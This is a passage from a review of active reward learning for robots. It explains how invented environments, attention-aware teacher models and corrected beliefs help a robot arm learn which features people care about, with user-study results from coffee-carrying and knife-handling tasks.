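CRED removes the ambiguity of the first town only if the environment parameters it can change separate the features in question. Villin and colleagues prove a version of this for demonstrations. Their upper limit on the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as the expert gives more demonstrations. The other comes from combinations of weights that matter in the new environment but that none of the available environments can reveal, and only a wider choice of environments can reduce it. In its navigation task, CRED can change the surfaces of streets, so it can learn about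 surfaces but not about something the robot doesn't measure, such as noise.

Tung and colleagues also assume that one set of weights holds in every scene, but people may not be so consistent. An owner might accept a robot on a muddy verge but object to it on a well-kept lawn, though the robot records both as grass. Answers about different invented towns would then push the grass weight in opposite directions, and the robot would learn an intermediate weight that suits neither place.

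Unrealistic scenes may add to this problem. When the computer chooses surfaces only for their information gain, it may turn a main road into grass, and it is unclear how well someone's answer about such a road applies to real ones. Realistic questions worked best in the racing-game experiments of Reddy and colleagues, which suggests some caution about using unrealistic ones. Finding a realistic range of environments to choose from is also an unsolved problem, according to He and Dragan.

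Both versions of CRED list computation as a limitation. If the computer tries 30 environments and plans for ten weight vectors in each, one question requires 300 plans and 1,350 calculations of information gain. This is manageable on a small street map, where planning is quick, but it could be very slow for a robot that needs a new round of reinforcement learning for every plan. Tung and colleagues suggest evaluating many environments in parallel, or training one policy that adapts quickly to different weights.

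Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, avoid the search. They object that optimising each question keeps the user waiting for a long time. In their car-racing experiments, a neural network first learns to simulate the game from recordings. A person then drives in the simulation for a few minutes, including some crashes, and the computer cuts the recorded drives into clips for comparison. With real users, this took significantly less computation than other ways of producing clips. The method relies on the driver to think of situations worth asking about, whereas CRED can find revealing ones that nobody had in mind.

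## Asking about what the teacher overlooked

An invented scene can put the right contrast on the screen, but the person still has to notice it. Demonstrations, which many robots receive before they ask their first question, have a similar weakness. A person guiding a robot arm by hand has to watch several things at once, and if they neglect one, the robot may conclude that it doesn't matter. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu look for signs of neglect in the demonstrations and have the robot request new ones. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), they use comparisons instead.

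### Indifferent or distracted

In the main example, a robot arm learns to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. It should hold the cup upright, stay close to the table and keep away from a laptop and a person. A teacher who concentrates on the cup might move it past the laptop at a distance of 15 centimetres in one demonstration and 50 in the next. Ordinary methods treat this variation as indifference to the laptop and give distance from it a weight near zero.

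Merker and colleagues describe the teacher with a separate β for each feature:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(ξ) + ...)

Each β measures how closely the teacher attended to one feature, whereas in 2020 Bobu and colleagues had estimated a single β for all of a person's input. The formula uses each feature's weight only after multiplying it by that feature's β, so a teacher with a laptop weight of 0.5 and a β of 0 is exactly as likely to give any demonstration as a teacher with a laptop weight of 0. More demonstrations cannot distinguish the two cases while the teacher keeps ignoring the laptop.

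### Finding the neglected feature

Their method, ASQ, starts with the variance of each feature, which measures how widely its values are spread across the demonstrations. What counts as a wide spread depends on the feature. The researchers therefore simulated teachers who attended to every possible combination of features, and recorded how large each variance tended to be with and without the teacher's attention. The computer then considers every set of features that the real teacher might have neglected:

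P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × product over features of P(variance | neglected or attended)

It picks the most probable set. In an invented example, the prior probability that the teacher neglected the laptop is one quarter, which is odds of 1 to 3. The observed spread in laptop distance is eight times as likely if the teacher neglected the laptop as if they didn't. The odds become 8 × 1/3, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.73.

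The distance to an apple on the table also varies widely, because nobody has a reason to control it. To avoid pointless requests, the language model GPT-5.2 judges which features a typical person would consider necessary, and the computer drops the others. With four relevant features out of eight, this cuts the number of possible sets from 256 to 16. But an owner with an unusual reason to care about the apple will never be asked about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask people whether the uncertain features matter to them.

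The test can detect that the teacher neglected a feature only if that feature's variance is high. Merker and colleagues also mention features that hardly change during training, such as the distance to an obstacle at the edge of the workspace. Such a feature has low variance whether or not the teacher attends to it, so the test may count it as well taught. The test also treats the variances as independent, though moving the arm away from the laptop may bring it closer to the person.

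### Asking for another demonstration

The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When the robot learns from all the demonstrations together, it gives the laptop feature a low β in the original ones and a high β in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features. Each feature's weight therefore depends mainly on demonstrations in which the teacher was focusing on that feature.

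In simulations, a program gave ten flawed demonstrations and up to five corrections. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, divided by the range of true rewards in the test set. ASQ scored higher than requests about random features, whichever of the four features the program had neglected. Neglecting the height above the table did little harm to the score, which was high from the start because motions that did well on the other three features also tended to do well on height.

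Twelve people then guided a physical robot arm by hand. They gave three demonstrations per task after a bare request, after watching the robot's attempt, or after the robot had named the neglected feature. The score rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 after a bare request and by 0.016 after the robot's attempt. These changes are small on a scale where the best and worst test trajectories differ by 1.

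The gain also depended on the separate β values. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the score by 0.017. When the computer used separate values for all three kinds of request, the kinds no longer differed significantly. But using separate values is justified only when there is evidence of what the person was attending to, and naming a feature makes that a reasonable guess. Participants told Merker and colleagues that they had emphasised the named feature in 23 of 24 tasks. After watching the robot's own attempt, they emphasised only other features in 9 of 24.

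Participants interpreted the request differently. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than before, while others kept as far away as they could. The average distance barely changed, but the spread between participants grew. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

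### Correcting the belief before asking

A comparison leaves less room for this misunderstanding, because the person picks one of two motions instead of inventing one. The simplest approach, keeping the belief from the demonstrations and choosing questions by information gain, may start the robot with a belief that is both confident and wrong. Suppose the belief is bell-shaped and puts the laptop weight at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the true weight is 0.5. The true weight then starts out about 270,000 times less probable than 0. If someone with the true weight would answer the questions correctly 88 per cent of the time, the robot would need about 38 answers on average before it considered the two weights equally probable.

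Merker and colleagues therefore correct the belief before the first question. They summarise it as a bell-shaped distribution and treat the features in three groups, as in this invented example:

| Feature | Group | Weight after demonstrations | Weight after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of the cup | Well taught | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.5 ± 0.1 |
| Distance to the laptop | Neglected | 0 ± 0.1 | Centred on 0, almost any value possible |
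| Distance to the apple | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.1 |

The only remaining limit on the laptop weight is that the whole weight vector can be no longer than 1. The apple's weight of 0.2 came from a chance pattern in the demonstrations. GPT-5.2 judges the apple feature ten times, and the more often it answers "irrelevant", the more tightly the correction holds that weight near zero. If all ten judgements are "irrelevant", the standard deviation is 0.1, the same as for the well-taught features. If seven are, it is 0.12.

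Information gain now favours questions about the laptop, though the formula hasn't changed. For simplicity, suppose the laptop weight is either −0.1 or 0.1 before the correction and either −0.5 or 0.5 after it. A question about two motions that differ only by 4 units of laptop distance yields 0.03 bits before the correction and 0.47 bits after it. A question about an equally large difference in the cup's angle, with a weight of either 0.4 or 0.6, yields only 0.01 bits.

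The researchers tested the correction in the coffee task and in a second simulation, where the arm carries a pointed utensil near a person, a stove and a ceiling rack. In 20 versions of these tasks, a simulated teacher had neglected one or two of the four relevant features. After five questions, the corrected belief scored 13.0 per cent higher than standard active learning, which kept the uncorrected belief. After ten, the advantage was 11.3 per cent. The largest advantage, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in the utensil task, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

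Asking about the right features was not enough to produce this gain. One competing method chose questions to reveal information about the neglected features but kept the flawed belief, and it learned more slowly than the method that corrected the belief. Another corrected only the irrelevant weights and achieved part of the gain.

A wrong diagnosis makes the starting belief worse. If the computer flags the cup's angle as neglected when the teacher had controlled it carefully, the correction discards a good estimate. The robot then has no preference for an upright cup until it learns one from the person's answers. In the coffee simulations with one neglected feature, such mistakes lowered the score before the first question. The method also keeps its original diagnosis regardless of the person's answers.

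### Telling people what to look at

*Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that questions that are informative for the robot may seem arbitrary or misleading to the person. People also overlook details. For *FARPLS* (2024), Lyu, Das and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a robot arm moving cans into bins. One had regarded knocking a can over as a serious fault until he saw the robot pick up a fallen can. The researchers then built an interface that highlights unusual features and the matching moments in the video. In a study with 42 people, those who used it took longer but answered more consistently.

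More answers do not necessarily make up for poor attention. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models an answer as

log-odds of choosing A = default tendency + β × (R(A) − R(B))

where β measures the attention that this particular comparison receives. As with the simulated hand's false grasp, an even split can hide a large difference. In one of Xing's examples, A is truly better than B, and B than C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to notice. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A might beat B 60 times and C 60 times, while B beats C 88 times. Every majority is right. But A has won 120 times and B 128, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives B the highest reward.

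When attention (β) is low, the number of answers needed to tell which of two motions is better grows in proportion to 1/β², so someone half as attentive has to answer about four times as many questions. Xing concludes that choosing better questions cannot replace attention. The argument is mathematical, and its main test used votes on chatbots rather than robots.

Merker and colleagues try to raise attention to the neglected feature by naming it before each question and asking the person to focus on it. Suppose motion A is better by 4 units on laptop distance, motion B is better by 4 units on the cup's angle, and both features have a true weight of 0.5. A person who considers both features is indifferent and picks A half the time. Someone who looks only at the laptop picks A with probability 0.88, so their answers are much stronger evidence about the laptop weight.

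The robot cannot learn from that answer how much tilt a given distance is worth. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, and then the score declined. Merker and colleagues attribute the decline to the limit on the length of the weight vector. If four features should each have a weight of 0.5 and the answers push the laptop's to 0.9, the other three, if equal, can have at most 0.25 each. The robot would then accept a badly tilted cup for a little more distance from the laptop. Explanations combined with the uncorrected belief ended up worse than no explanations, because the answers also provided no evidence against the false weights on irrelevant features.

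One remedy would be to broaden the person's focus once the weight on the neglected feature is clearer, but nobody has tested when to do so. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) have people say which example they prefer and which of its features they prefer. This requires more from people but doesn't rely on the robot to find the neglected feature.

### Eighty questions each

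Merker and colleagues then tested the corrected belief and the explanations with 12 people on the coffee task. Each person tried all four combinations (neither, either one alone, and both), with ten questions about each of two neglected features. A simulated teacher had supplied the flawed demonstrations, so everyone started from the same belief.

The corrected belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and by similar amounts. Using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. With explanations, people found the questions easier and understood their purpose better, and their workload fell from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. However, they did not rank the versions with explanations significantly higher. One participant liked balancing the features, and another was unsure how much priority to give the feature named in the explanation.

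Explanations without the corrected belief helped people but not the simulated users. A simulated user weighs every feature when it gets no explanation, and only the named feature when it gets one. People probably behave differently. They may miss a feature until someone mentions it, and then still pay some attention to the others.

The study did not test the diagnosis, because the robot always named the correct feature. Participants also heard all four goals before each set of questions, so they were less likely to overlook one than an owner at home would be.

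Merker and colleagues compared the effort of answering comparisons with that of giving new demonstrations, using ratings from the 12 people who had guided the physical arm after an explanation. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations, a significant difference. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that came mostly from physical demand and could be due to chance. They compared only effort, so it remains unknown whether ten comparisons teach a robot as much as three demonstrations.

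### Why the questions stayed in simulation

Participants saw the motions in simulation, although the researchers had a real arm. A question may show any motion, including one that hits the laptop, so running the motions on hardware would be unsafe without a filter to block dangerous ones. But with a filter, people would see only acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues' finding that reward models trained mostly on good behaviour give high scores to behaviour people reject.

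That finding concerned large video models. A weighted sum is less vulnerable because what the robot learns about 40 and 60 centimetres from the laptop also applies at 10 centimetres. Even so, a filter would slow learning. If it halved the largest difference in distance that a question could show, the robot would need about four times as many answers when the differences in return are small. A neural network might learn nothing reliable about the distances that the filter removed, much as the feeding arm learned the wrong rule for positions behind the head.

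The researchers ran the finished rewards on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. The arm was supposed to stay away from a stove and a cat and not point the blade at the cat. After ten questions, the motions chosen with the corrected belief kept clear of both, whichever feature the demonstrations had neglected. With standard active learning, the knife passed closer to whichever of the two the demonstrations had neglected, and much closer when it was the cat.

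When the neglected feature was the blade's direction, every method did about equally well, including random questions. The stored motions pointed the knife in many directions, so almost any comparison revealed something about that feature. Motions that avoided both the cat and the stove were rarer, so fewer comparisons could teach the robot to balance the two.

The kitchen setup had another flaw that no set of weights could correct. The robot measured its distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the gripper could pass close to the edge of the stove and still appear to be well away from it.
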